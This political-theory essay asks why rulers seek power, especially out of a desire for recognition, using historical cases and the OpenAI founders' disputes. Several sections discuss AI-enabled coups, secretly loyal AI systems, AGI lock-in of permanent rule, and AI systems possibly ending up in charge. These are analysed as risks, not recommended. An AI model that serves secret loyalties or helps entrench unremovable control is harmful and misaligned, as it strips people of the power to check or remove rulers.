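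Fear explains why rulers keep power better than it explains why they seize it. Someone who fears the fate of fallen dictators can avoid it by never taking power. Fear can still lead a person to seize power if high office would protect him from enemies he already has. Julius Caesar may have marched on Rome in 49 BC partly because he expected his enemies to put him on trial once he gave up his command. But he wrote that his standing had always mattered more to him than his life.

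### Rival societies and tired members

Competition between societies can concentrate power even if nobody wants it concentrated. If only one of four neighbouring peoples has a chief who can order every man to fight, he may conquer the other three, or they may accept chiefs of their own to stop him. Either way, after a few generations all four peoples live under a powerful chief, although three would have preferred not to.

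*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) used Seshat, a database of past societies, to test 17 possible causes of the growth of large, complex societies, in more than 100,000 combinations. The best-supported combination was more productive farming together with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC.

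This is good but indirect evidence that war mattered. Complexity Science Hub's *blossoms through time* explains that the researchers used military technology as a proxy for how intensely societies fought one another. However, a rich state can afford better weapons even when nobody threatens it. The researchers also measured farming by what each society harvested, whereas Mayshar and colleagues estimated what the land could yield. If states improved harvests by digging canals, that might help explain why the two teams disagree about productive farming. Complexity also isn't the same as concentrated power, since a large country can have many officials and still divide power among them.

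War and the desire for recognition may overlap as explanations. If Lebow is right that rulers have usually fought for standing, the desire for recognition may have helped cause the wars that made societies larger. But the peoples those rulers attacked had to organise or submit, whether or not they cared about standing.

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, found that power becomes concentrated even in organisations that exist to oppose it. In *Political Parties* (1911), he studied socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats. Hundreds of thousands of members can't settle every question in a meeting, so they elect full-time officials. The officials learn how the party works and control its newspapers and funds. Most members are tired after work and glad to leave the job to someone else. Officials who lose their posts may have to go back to the factory, so they use these advantages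 to stay in office. Michels concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy", and called this an iron law.

The American printers' union was an exception to Michels's law. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes how two parties within the union regularly replaced each other in office through elections. Printers often worked at night and spent their free time together, so they had clubs that the union's leaders didn't control. The leaders also earned little more than ordinary printers, so they had less to lose by going back to printing. Michels's law is better understood as a tendency that grows stronger when leaders have more to lose. An oligarchy in a party also doesn't amount to domination as long as members can leave.

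### Power for a good cause

Power is useful for almost any purpose. Someone who wants to end malaria, spread a religion or protect a forest can usually do more by controlling a government than by petitioning one. A sincere wish to do good can therefore lead people to seek power, and they may be less embarrassed about seeking it than people who only want to be rich.

Robert Moses began as a reformer who wanted New York City to appoint its employees on merit. The politicians who handed out the jobs defeated him. According to Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974), Moses learned from this that ideals were useless without power. He drafted laws that created posts for himself, held twelve posts at once, and built parks, bridges and expressways until 1968. He ran for office only once, in 1934, and lost badly. His expressways displaced many thousands of people, who could not vote him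 out. Caro thinks Moses came to want power for its own sake. That is plausible, but each new bridge also gave him a public justification for keeping it.

A wish to do good may also have fewer limits than a wish for recognition, since a man who wants to be first among the people he knows can stop when he has impressed them. A man who wants to save everyone has a reason to seek power over everyone, and a reason to make his rule permanent if he believes his successors will undo his work. So some people might want unlimited and permanent rule, as the last two claims in the chain require, without caring about recognition at all.

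### Wanting to rule and being able to

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thought the wish to dominate was common even among people who had no rulers. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), he surveyed accounts of 48 small societies, including many foraging bands. When a man tried to order the others about, they mocked him, ignored him or moved away, and in serious cases they killed him. The !Kung who belittled a good hunter's meat were using one of the milder methods. Richard Lee also recorded how a !Kung community ambushed a man called /Twi, who had killed several people. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died the women joined in stabbing the body, so that everyone shared the responsibility.

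On Boehm's account, some members of these bands wanted to dominate, but the bands gave them no opportunity. Olson explains the lack of rulers differently. He says foragers decide things by consensus because each family gains a noticeable share of the benefits of peace, and they have little reason to keep captives, who produce too little to justify guarding them. Boehm's evidence that bands mocked boasters doesn't prove that the boasters wanted to rule, since a man who boasts about his kill may want praise and have no interest in giving orders. And when a man did try to dominate a band, the accounts rarely show whether he wanted recognition, food, wives or a quiet life.

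Still, a small calculation shows why Boehm's point matters. Suppose one adult in twenty wants to dominate the others. A band with 25 adults then has about a 72% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.95^25 ≈ 0.72). Most bands would therefore have no ruler despite including someone who wants to rule. The difference between these bands and a kingdom would have to come mainly from opportunity, such as grain that a king can seize or a desert that keeps people from leaving.

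The result changes if a strong wish to rule is rare. If only one adult in ten thousand has it, only about one band in 400 would include such a person, and most bands would never have to stop one from taking power. A kingdom with a million adults would have about a hundred. Large societies would then have rulers partly because they have more people who badly want to rule. People in the kingdom still needn't want power more, on average, than people in the bands.

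So opportunity probably explains more of the difference between societies than motive does, though motive still matters. A desire found in every society can contribute to tyranny without explaining why tyranny arises in some societies and not others. If nobody wanted to dominate anyone, fewer people would use control of stored grain to become tyrants, though war and organisation might still produce some.

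Olson explains democracy in a similar way. He thinks the rewards of autocracy are so great that some people will always want it, and that democracy emerges when nobody is strong enough to seize power. After the English civil wars and the revolution of 1688–89, no faction could defeat all the others. Their supporters also lived among one another, so the leaders couldn't divide the country into small autocracies. The factions settled for independent judges, a Bill of Rights and a parliament that included them all. On this account, English government became freer even though politicians hadn't become less ambitious. Opportunities can also change much faster than desires, as they did in the Congo in 2000 and may again with advanced AI.

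### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts for a ruler with only one motive, or under only one of the two impersonal pressures. The motives include wanting power for its own sake, for which the experiments with secret choices gave some evidence.

| Why power becomes concentrated | He would be safe out of office | He has all the money he wants | He can have great honour without office | Nobody can see his power |
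|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants recognition as superior | Stays | Stays | Leaves, if the honour is great enough | Loses interest |
| He wants to live off his subjects | Stays | Leaves | Stays | Doesn't mind |
| He is afraid of losing office | Leaves | Stays, unless money can buy safety | Stays, unless the honour protects him | Minds only if visible power deters his enemies |
| He wants power for its own sake | Stays | Stays | Stays | Doesn't mind |
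| He needs power for some other goal | Stays until he has achieved it | Stays if money can't achieve it | Stays until he has achieved it | Doesn't mind |
| Rival societies threaten his own | If he leaves, his successor is just as powerful | The same | The same | Keeps it if it helps to win wars |
| The organisation depends on its officials | If he leaves, another small group takes over | The same | The same | Gains more, since members can't object |

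The last two columns are the most useful for testing recognition, because money and safety often come with office, but honour and visibility can sometimes be separated from it. In Japan, for most of the time from the late twelfth century to 1868, military rulers called shoguns governed while the emperor kept the highest rank and the most sacred ceremonies. No shogun took the throne, which suggests that they cared more about control than about formal rank. Honour without power was also not enough for at least two emperors. Go-Toba raised a revolt in 1221, after he had retired, and the shogunate exiled him. Go-Daigo helped to bring down the same shogunate in 1333.

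The example still doesn't rule out recognition as a motive. Everybody knew who governed, so a shogun received plenty of deference without the title of emperor. Go-Toba may also have felt that deference from men who could exile him was hollow, much as Hegel's master finds his slave's recognition hollow. A ruler whose power was secret would be a better test, but historians seldom find out about rulers who kept that secret successfully.

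### Napoleon refuses terms

In the summer of 1813, Napoleon had to choose between giving up territory and fighting Austria as well as Russia and Prussia. He had lost most of an army in Russia the year before, raised another, won two battles in the spring and agreed to an armistice. On 26 June, Austria's foreign minister, Clemens von Metternich, met him in Dresden for eight hours.

Metternich later wrote that Napoleon told him why he couldn't make the peace Austria wanted. Napoleon said that kings born to the throne could lose twenty times and go back to their palaces, but he was an upstart, and his rule would end once he was no longer strong and therefore feared. According to Metternich, he also asked whether he was expected to degrade himself, and said he would sooner die than give up any land.

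Napoleon did eventually offer some land. According to the summary in Weapons and Warfare, his reply to Austria's four conditions agreed to abandon the Poles and hand over much of Illyria, on the Adriatic. But he conceded nothing on the north German ports and refused to let Prussia have Danzig. The reply arrived the day after the armistice expired. Austria declared war, and by the following April he had lost his throne.

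Fear of losing his throne fits Napoleon's refusal well. Francis of Austria had lost several wars to him, and Frederick William of Prussia had lost about half his kingdom, yet both were still on their thrones. Napoleon had reason to doubt that he would keep his own after a defeat. In October 1812, while Napoleon was in Russia, a general named Malet announced that the emperor was dead and briefly took control of part of the government in Paris. Hardly anyone seems to have thought of proclaiming Napoleon's infant son emperor.

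A desire for recognition would explain Napoleon's refusal just as well. He had made himself an emperor and married Francis's daughter, and now the old dynasties were asking him to accept their terms. France could have been safe without Danzig. But if he thought giving it up would make him look weak, either fear or pride would have led him to refuse. He may also have expected to win, or believed that the allies would answer any concession with new demands, and so could have refused without being especially proud or frightened.

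There are also doubts about whether Napoleon made the remark. Price (2012), in *Napoleon and Metternich in 1813*, notes that the three published accounts of the meeting, two of them by Metternich, are incomplete and contradict one another. The introduction to Metternich's autobiography dates from 1844, three decades after the meeting, and *Metternich und Napoleon*, an article in German, observes that he tends in the autobiography to project later insights into earlier years. Metternich had served a hereditary emperor for most of his life, so he had reason to like a story in which Napoleon admits that hereditary rulers are more secure. Price draws on a letter that Metternich wrote to his wife two days after the meeting and a record that Napoleon's aide Caulaincourt took down from Napoleon's own words within hours. These are better evidence of what the two men discussed, although each man had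 an interest in how he came across.

Napoleon's later choices help a little in telling pride from fear. Early in 1814, with enemy armies inside France, the allies offered him peace if he accepted roughly the borders France had had before the Revolution. He could have kept his throne, but he refused. This looks more like pride than fear, unless he thought the French would overthrow him for accepting. French opinion therefore matters, and Price also examines how far the public supported him in refusing a "dishonourable" peace. If most people wanted peace on almost any terms, as the many young men hiding from conscription did, refusing was probably more dangerous than accepting.

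If Napoleon did make the remark, he was describing recognition mainly as a means of keeping power. Francis could be humiliated and keep his throne because his subjects accepted him as emperor whether he won or lost. Napoleon thought people accepted him only as long as he kept winning, so he might have lost his throne after a public humiliation even if he hadn't minded it.

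## What would a ruler who wants recognition do with advanced AI?

In April 1814, with the allies in Paris, Napoleon wanted to march on the city, but his marshals refused to go on fighting. He insisted that the army would obey him, and according to a well-known story Marshal Ney replied that it would obey its generals. Napoleon gave up his throne within days. If his soldiers had been machines that took orders only from him, the allies might still have beaten him, but Ney couldn't have stopped him from attacking.

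### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to produce goods that can be taxed, and any of these people can refuse. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The unions called a general strike, many civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, and he gave up within a week.

Large projects need many willing people. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. The leader of such a project has to convince that many people that it is at least tolerable, but wouldn't have to convince AI systems that did the same work.

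Stead and Hobbs describe two checks on leaders that AI could weaken. Heads of state depend on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, who can depose them, and company leaders depend on boards and executives in a similar way. Rulers also depend on ordinary people to work, buy things, serve in the army and enforce the law, which gives those people some power over them. A leader whose AI systems filled all these roles could ignore both groups. Better control over AI wouldn't solve this problem. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a LessWrong essay, assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want and argues that this gives those operators immense power over everyone else.

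AI could also remove a selfish reason for treating people well. Olson's stationary bandit would pay for schools if they raised his tax revenue enough, but if AI did nearly all the work, schooling would add almost nothing to that revenue. 80,000 Hours applies the same reasoning to democracies. Their governments now have an economic interest in keeping citizens healthy and productive, but they might lose that interest if AI companies paid most of the taxes.

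Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), worry that AI systems could be loyal to the head of an institution instead of to the law, that they could be secretly loyal to someone, and that a small group could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. A group might also gain control more slowly, by becoming far richer than everyone else or by shaping what people know. Hadshar told Qureshi in an interview that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speeds, and that a vast, fast AI workforce might get round them.

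None of this is certain. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. Several developers might keep roughly equal systems. Most powerful people would lose if one small group took over, so they have a reason to resist. A plotter who wasn't sure his AI systems would obey him might also be afraid to use them.

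These authors explain how someone could rule without much human help, but they don't discuss whether he would still want people's recognition. Some philosophers have asked whether people and machines can recognise each other, but they were not writing about dictators. The claims below about such a ruler's choices are therefore untested inferences from both kinds of work.

### If he wants people to admire him freely

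AI could replace the work of a ruler's subjects without replacing their opinion of him. A ruler who has AI soldiers, officials and workers, and whom nobody can remove, has no further use for his subjects if he wants only money. But if he wants admiration that they are free to withhold, he has a reason to keep them alive, educated enough to judge him, and free enough that their praise is evidence of what they think. Hegel similarly argued that a master cannot get satisfying recognition from a bondsman, because the master does not regard him as an independent person.

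A ruler whose power was secure could grant freedom at less risk to himself. Dictators silence critics partly because critics can start revolts. 80,000 Hours notes that leaders who were guaranteed to stay in power forever would have no rational incentive to restrict speech or torture dissidents, although spite and fanaticism might still lead them to do so. According to one story, Frederick the Great of Prussia saw a crowd straining to look at a caricature of him and told his servant to hang it lower. He could safely tolerate mockery because he had one of the best armies in Europe, and a ruler with an army of machines could do so even more safely.

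But a ruler who wants recognition would leave people free only if he can tell free praise from forced praise and cares about the difference. He must also tolerate hearing that some people despise him, which Haman could not do, and he must want the regard of ordinary people, not just of a small circle.

Even then he might not need many of them. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) considers a person who wants to be richer than as many others as possible. Extra wealth matters less to him as he overtakes more people, and it stops mattering once he is the richest. Esteem might work the same way for a ruler who wants to be the most esteemed. Even if he met a hundred new admirers every day, he would need about 27 years to meet a million. So this motive gives him a reason to keep some people alive and partly free, but a rather weak reason to keep eight billion.

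His subjects would also know that they could speak freely only as long as he allowed it, so they would probably be careful. Their praise would still count for little in the earlier calculation, which weighted regard by freedom. He could make it count for more by setting up AI systems that protected his critics even from him, but he would then give up some of his power over them. Some rulers may well prefer control to better praise, since two in five people in Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment paid for control that nobody could see.

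### If manufactured admiration is enough

A less demanding ruler could manufacture admiration. He could control what people learn about him, so that they sincerely admired a false picture of him. Or he could choose what his subjects want. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), expects that most new beings will be AI systems whose preferences somebody designs, and that people will probably become able to choose their children's preferences too. He thinks a future dictator's subjects would be much more likely to endorse him than to hate him in secret. A ruler who knew his subjects would never rebel wouldn't need to watch them.

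MacAskill also imagines Stalin copying his own mind to fill every position in the Politburo, the police and the army. MacAskill uses the example to show how a regime could last, but the copies would have done little to satisfy a desire for recognition, because their admiration would only have reflected Stalin's opinion of himself. They might also have plotted against one another, since Stalin was a skilled plotter.

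A ruler might not enjoy admiration that he had manufactured. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith says that a woman who paints her face should take little pride in compliments on her complexion, and that only very frivolous people can enjoy praise they know they haven't earned. But some people in Charness and colleagues' experiment paid to inflate their own results, so unearned rank was apparently worth something to them.

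In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 students play a guessing game with a computer that commented on their work. Some of them knew that its praise had nothing to do with how well they had done. They still felt better, and thought they had done better, than people who got neutral comments, and the effect was much the same for those who believed the praise was sincere. The sample was small. The praise was also brief, so people might tire of it over a year. Still, a ruler might enjoy praise from an AI that was more convincing, especially if he could partly forget that he had ordered it.

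He might even do without admirers. MacAskill suggests people will one day be able to choose their own beliefs precisely, so a zealot could make himself unable to doubt his religion. A ruler could similarly make himself certain that his subjects loved him, and he would then need neither their love nor the subjects themselves. If a ruler is satisfied with any of these substitutes, his desire for recognition does not protect anyone.

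### Can an AI system give recognition?

Whether praise from AI is only a substitute for recognition depends on whether AI can really recognise anyone. In *The tragedy of the master* (2015), Mark Coeckelbergh applies Hegel's master and slave to machines and argues that we should worry less about automation making us slaves than about it leaving us as masters. The master becomes vulnerable because he depends on his machines, and alienated because they do his work on nature for him. He also becomes automated himself. Coeckelbergh thinks work gives people contact with nature, which repairing a machine restores but watching over one doesn't. A surgeon who operates through a robot is in between, since the action remains largely in her hands.

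Coeckelbergh then criticises his own argument and questions whether we should think about technology in terms of masters and slaves at all. He thinks these terms are more useful for drawing attention to relations between people, including power and unemployment. His account of the master describes what people lose when they stop working. A ruler could lose all of that and still have a machine that acknowledged him, so we need a separate argument about whether machines can acknowledge anyone.

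One argument that machines cannot recognise people is that recognition requires a mind. Ikäheimo, in *Robots and recognition*, holds that recognition in what he calls the purely intersubjective sense is fundamental to having a mind as we know it. He allows that robots might be proper objects of recognition in other senses, whatever their mental capacities. Higgins, in *Inside the Canny Valley*, draws on Heidegger and Sartre to argue that people become human through a continuing two-way process with others, and that this is a nearly insurmountable obstacle to humanlike AI. On either view, an AI system could praise a ruler without recognising him.

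Ingar Brinck and Christian Balkenius defend a less demanding account of recognition, which they call deflationary, in *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020). They focus on how recognition shows in behaviour. If recognition were only behaviour, a robot that looked up when the ruler came in and treated him differently from other people might already be giving him some. But a courtier who hates the ruler could do the same, so behaviour alone can't be what Hegel's master wanted.

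Gertz, in *The Master/iSlave Dialectic*, argues that a technological object can fill the role of Hegel's "other", and describes soldiers who name their robots, protect them and even risk their lives to save them. Juchniewicz (2024) argues, from technology's vulnerability and resistance, that people can recognise it without getting anything back. Both works are mostly about the recognition people give machines, whereas the ruler wants to receive it. For Hegel, though, the two are connected, because another's regard satisfies me only if I think his judgement counts. A ruler who treated his AI adviser as the soldiers treated their robots might value its good opinion, though it is less clear that he should.

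Whether an AI system can choose to admire a ruler may matter more than whether it is conscious. Suppose a system had experiences and sincerely admired the ruler, but only because he had ordered his engineers to make it do so. Hegel thought that another being can confirm my importance because it can choose to yield to me, and this system could not choose. Its admiration would satisfy Hegel's master only if it were also able to conclude that he didn't deserve it.

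A ruler might use loyal AI systems in his army and an independent one to judge him. But if the independent system disliked his verses, he would be tempted to have it retrained to like them, which could be done the same day. A king could exile a court poet who disliked his verses, but he couldn't change the poet's opinion. The ruler would have to bind himself not to retrain the system, and trust that his engineers hadn't quietly done it to please him.

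### If only a few people's opinions count

Some rulers might not care what ordinary people or AI systems think. Patterson's slaveholders could get their honour from one another, and a ruler might want recognition only from other heads of state, a few scientists, or the rivals he beat to the technology. He needs peers whom he respects and doesn't control. How he treats his subjects then depends heavily on what those peers admire. If they compete over whose citizens live best, his subjects may do very well without having any say, but he has little reason to spend resources on them if his peers admire conquest or enormous monuments.

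A ruler who wants recognition would also have a reason not to rule everyone. Once he had defeated the last independent rival, nobody whose opinion he valued could refuse him anything, so their recognition would mean less to him. He might not realize this until afterwards, because beating a rival is a good way to impress the remaining ones.

A ruler might instead care mostly about how he is remembered. The Roman emperor Domitian executed two authors for praising dead opponents of the emperors and had the books burned. After his assassination in AD 96, the Senate had his images torn down, and Tacitus, whose career had advanced under him, described him as a tyrant. Domitian could control what people wrote only while he was alive, but AI might let a later ruler keep that control after his death.

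### How AI could make rule last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make extremely lasting institutions possible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Their argument has three parts:

1. People could store detailed goals digitally, with error correction and copies in many places, so that the goals didn't change as they passed from one generation to the next.
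2. AI systems could carry out the goals. If a system that had been working for years might have drifted, the institution could start up an untouched copy of the original and ask it to judge.
3. If the institution already had uncontested military and economic power, it could use loyal AI systems to stop anyone from building a rival.

They conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years unless it met a stronger alien civilisation or ran out of resources.

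They also suggest letting many copies with slightly different histories vote. If each copy had a 10% chance of misjudging a case and the errors were independent, a majority of five copies would misjudge it about 0.9% of the time. But voting helps only with random errors. If the ruler had described his wishes badly, all five copies would repeat the mistake.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue a chosen goal. They suspect that enough time and effort would solve this problem. They expect that AI systems, not a human ruler, could end up in charge if people build ever more capable systems without solving it.

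A ruler might also use AI to avoid dying. MacAskill's Forethought essay suggests that AI-driven research could greatly extend human life, or that a ruler could have a digital copy of his mind. Without such technology, Strauss's Universal and Final Tyrant would eventually have died, and his successors might have been milder. MacAskill also thinks that new technology may stop threatening rulers' power once people have discovered nearly everything.

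A ruler needn't have all these means from the start. Suppose he can hold power for ten years and uses that time to secure another 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if each stage makes the next one safer. If the ruler had a 10% chance of falling in the first stage and the chance halved at every later stage, he would have about an 81% chance of never falling. If the chance stayed at 10%, he would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages and would almost certainly fall eventually.

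MacAskill and Assadi think the most plausible routes to lock-in are institutions that AGI enforces and the division of space, because a group that held a distant star system could probably defend it even against a much stronger attacker. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Their estimate includes more than dictatorship, since a democratic constitution or a division of territory could also last.

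### Would he want it to last?

A desire for fame seems to give rulers a reason to make their legacy permanent, since people who want to be great usually want to be remembered as great. Lincoln feared a man who would tear down his predecessors' monuments because he couldn't bear to add to them. Such a man has an obvious reason to stop anyone from ever tearing down his own.

Recognition guaranteed in advance is not freely given. Suppose a ruler sets up an AI system to make every schoolchild praise him for the next thousand years. Their praise wouldn't depend on what they would otherwise have thought of him. A ruler who understood this might lock in other things instead, such as an archive that nobody can alter and a rule that historians may write what they like. This would help later generations judge him fairly, without guaranteeing that they would praise him.

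Whether he took that risk would depend partly on what he had done. If he valued free admiration five times as much as guaranteed praise, and didn't mind contempt, he should let people judge him freely whenever the chance that they would admire him was more than one in five. A ruler who had murdered his opponents might put his chances much lower, so the rulers with the worst records have the most reason to settle for guaranteed praise.

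Other motives have different implications for permanence:

| What he mainly wants | What he would want to last | What might persuade him to let his rule end |
|---|---|---|
| Free people's esteem | His reputation | Greater honour for leaving |
| Safety | His protection | A guarantee that his enemies can't break |
| Wealth | His income | Secure ownership of enough property |
| The success of an ideology | The ideology, even after he is dead | Confidence that his successors will keep to it |
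| Power for its own sake | His control | Probably nothing |

AI could make some of these rulers easier to remove. Charles Taylor left Liberia in return for a refuge that didn't last. MacAskill thinks countries could use AI systems to enforce treaties if each side could verify what the systems would do. A similar arrangement might one day convince a frightened dictator that a promise of safety would be kept. But it would protect him whatever crimes he had committed, and he might prefer to spend his last years in office making himself impossible to remove.

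Ideology gives a ruler the strongest reason to seek permanent control, because a believer, unlike a merely greedy man, usually cares what happens after his death. MacAskill observes that failing to lock in one's values can look morally reckless, because a future regime might replace them with terrible ones. MacAskill and Assadi add that a believer may never feel he has enough resources, since he can always build another temple to his god.

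So the fifth claim in the chain, that people who want recognition would want to rule permanently, doesn't follow from that desire alone. It holds for a ruler who fears rivals for his fame or is content with guaranteed praise, but a ruler who wants posterity to judge him freely has a reason to give up power at some point.

### Malevolent rulers and ordinary ones

Some people might do much worse with permanent power than seek praise. In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann discuss people who score high on narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism. They cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and argue that advanced technology could make such leaders far more dangerous. MacAskill likewise expects these traits to be more common among potential world dictators than in the general population, and says such a ruler might torture his enemies for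 entertainment.

Narcissism includes a wish for admiration, so this concern overlaps with the desire for recognition. Sadism overlaps less, because a sadist needs other people to suffer, not to think well of him. Whether a ruler's need for other people is reassuring therefore depends on what he needs them for. Permanent security might lead a vain ruler to relax censorship, but a cruel ruler would no longer face any risk of losing power.

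Ordinary motives could be enough, though. 80,000 Hours lists extreme selfishness alongside malevolence, and adds that power could corrupt people who start with good intentions. A secure ruler would face no consequences for ignoring other people's interests whenever they became inconvenient. MacAskill points out that rulers who could live indefinitely would want to keep power out of self-interest alone, even if they had no wish to shape the world after their deaths. They would also have no obvious point at which to step down.

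How much malevolence matters depends on how much more likely malevolent people are to seize power. Suppose that 1% of people are malevolent and that each is ten times as likely as anyone else to seize power. About 9% of those who seized power would then be malevolent (10 ÷ 109), and even a perfect test for malevolence would not flag the other 91%. If malevolent people were a hundred times as likely to seize power, the share would be about half. 80,000 Hours proposes training AI systems to follow the law and auditing them for secret loyalties. Such rules would apply to every leader, so they would not depend on judging each leader's character.

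## What is known about the motives of AI developers and governments?

Outsiders can rarely tell what a leader wants, which is one reason to favor rules that bind every leader. But they have unusually good evidence about a few AI developers. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and sued it in 2024. The lawsuit made public some of the founders' messages to one another and parts of one founder's diary, written while they were deciding who would control the company.

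People who describe their own motives to donors, voters or a jury have a reason to flatter themselves, and people who describe a rival's motives have a reason to make the rival look bad. A person's actions and private writings are usually better evidence, but each is evidence about a single decision, not about the person's character.

### Why OpenAI's founders wanted to build AI

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this message and many later ones. Altman proposed that a non-profit should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people, including Musk, Bill Gates and Altman himself, would decide what that meant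 when it wasn't obvious. Musk agreed. Yet by December they were drafting an announcement that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few".

Musk's early emails express great fear. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, that DeepMind, an AI company Google had bought, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He attributed to DeepMind a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" but gave no evidence for it. The exchange was private and about salaries, so he wasn't trying to impress the public. His reasoning resembles Hobbes's, in that someone who would be content if nobody controlled AI may still try to build it first because he distrusts the others who are trying.

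At the trial in 2026, Musk traced OpenAI's origin to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he said had once called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species (Fortune, 2026). The insult could have moved him through a desire for recognition or through fear, since it would also have alarmed anyone who thought that Google might build a superhuman AI and that Page wouldn't mind if it replaced people. An apology from Page would have satisfied Musk if he only felt slighted, but not if he was afraid and Google kept its lead.

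Money is a poor explanation for why OpenAI's first hires joined. Members of its founding team earned $275,000 a year plus a small stake in Y Combinator, while one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. A researcher might accept lower pay because he believed in the mission, or because he wanted to work with people he admired and be admired by them.

Musk once said it would be worth far more than $50 million for OpenAI not to look like part of Microsoft's marketing. In September 2016 Microsoft had offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on condition that it helped to promote Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous. Microsoft dropped the condition, and he agreed to a new version of the deal as long as Microsoft didn't use it in its publicity. OpenAI got the computing, so Musk never had to choose between the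 discount and how OpenAI looked. OpenAI also had a practical reason to look independent, since it was recruiting people who could earn more elsewhere.

### The argument over who would be in charge

By the summer of 2017 the founders doubted that a non-profit could raise enough money to compete with Google, so they negotiated over a new company. Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares. In an email of 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He could appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and the scientist Ilya Sutskever would hold three more seats. The board would then grow to 12 or 16 members. With 16 members, he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called the least he would be comfortable with.

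Under this plan, Musk's share of the board would have fallen from 57% (4 ÷ 7) to 25% (4 ÷ 16). But new members could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so once Musk had filled his four seats, he could have rejected every new member and kept his majority indefinitely. Nothing in the email suggests that he meant to. He wrote that if everyone else they had asked to join the board was against them, they should probably lose.

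A week later Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, told Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (rule by whoever controlled AGI). He and Brockman shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, might create one. They therefore thought it a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they thought the negotiation had shown that absolute control was extremely important to him.

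Their example was that Musk had apparently said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was "the one who is in charge", although he had also said he hated the job. This desire for recognition is closer to that of Kojève's statesman than anything else in the emails, because being in charge would not have been enough for Musk unless other people knew it.

But this was his opponents' version of what he said, given during an argument. A company may also run better when staff and investors know who makes the final decision. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes Brockman's notes from that November, in which Musk offered to "diminish my own title" if that would bring in donors. Someone who wanted the title for its own sake would probably have been more reluctant, although by then the plan for a company had collapsed and the title was worth less.

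Sutskever and Brockman also questioned Altman's motives. They said they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it was connected with his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control. This admission is some of the best evidence in the emails because it made them look worse.

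Musk answered within ten minutes that he had had enough. He said he wouldn't give OpenAI more money until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was a fool funding their start-up. He left the board the following February, after saying that his car company, Tesla, was the only realistic way to compete with Google.

OpenAI has since published more of what it says were Musk's reasons, including a plan to raise $80 billion for a city on Mars and bad experiences at companies he hadn't fully controlled. If he had only wanted money for Mars, a large enough stake without control should have satisfied him. According to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Elon Musk sought $80B for Mars colonization, OpenAI president says in trial*, Brockman testified that "in the end, he needed full control" and that Musk said he would decide when to give it up.

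Altman testified that Musk trusted only himself to make the right decisions when they weren't obvious to others (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). If that is accurate, Musk's motive resembles the self-reliance that Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux found in their experiments, which is different from enjoying power over people or wanting their praise.

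Altman also said that the founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and that Musk suggested it might pass to his children. This is the closest evidence in the case of a wish for permanent rule, but it is a remark from a private meeting that Musk's opponents in a lawsuit recalled about nine years later. Owners usually leave their shares to their children, and few of them intend to found a dynasty. The evidence would be stronger if Musk had rejected a definite offer to have his control end at his death.

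### A diary and a verdict

Brockman's notes are more revealing than the testimony because he wasn't writing for a jury. According to Fortune (2026), the judge's order sending the case to trial quoted a September 2017 entry in which he wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose, then asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer read this to the court and had Brockman confirm that he had put no money into OpenAI and now held a stake worth roughly $30 billion.

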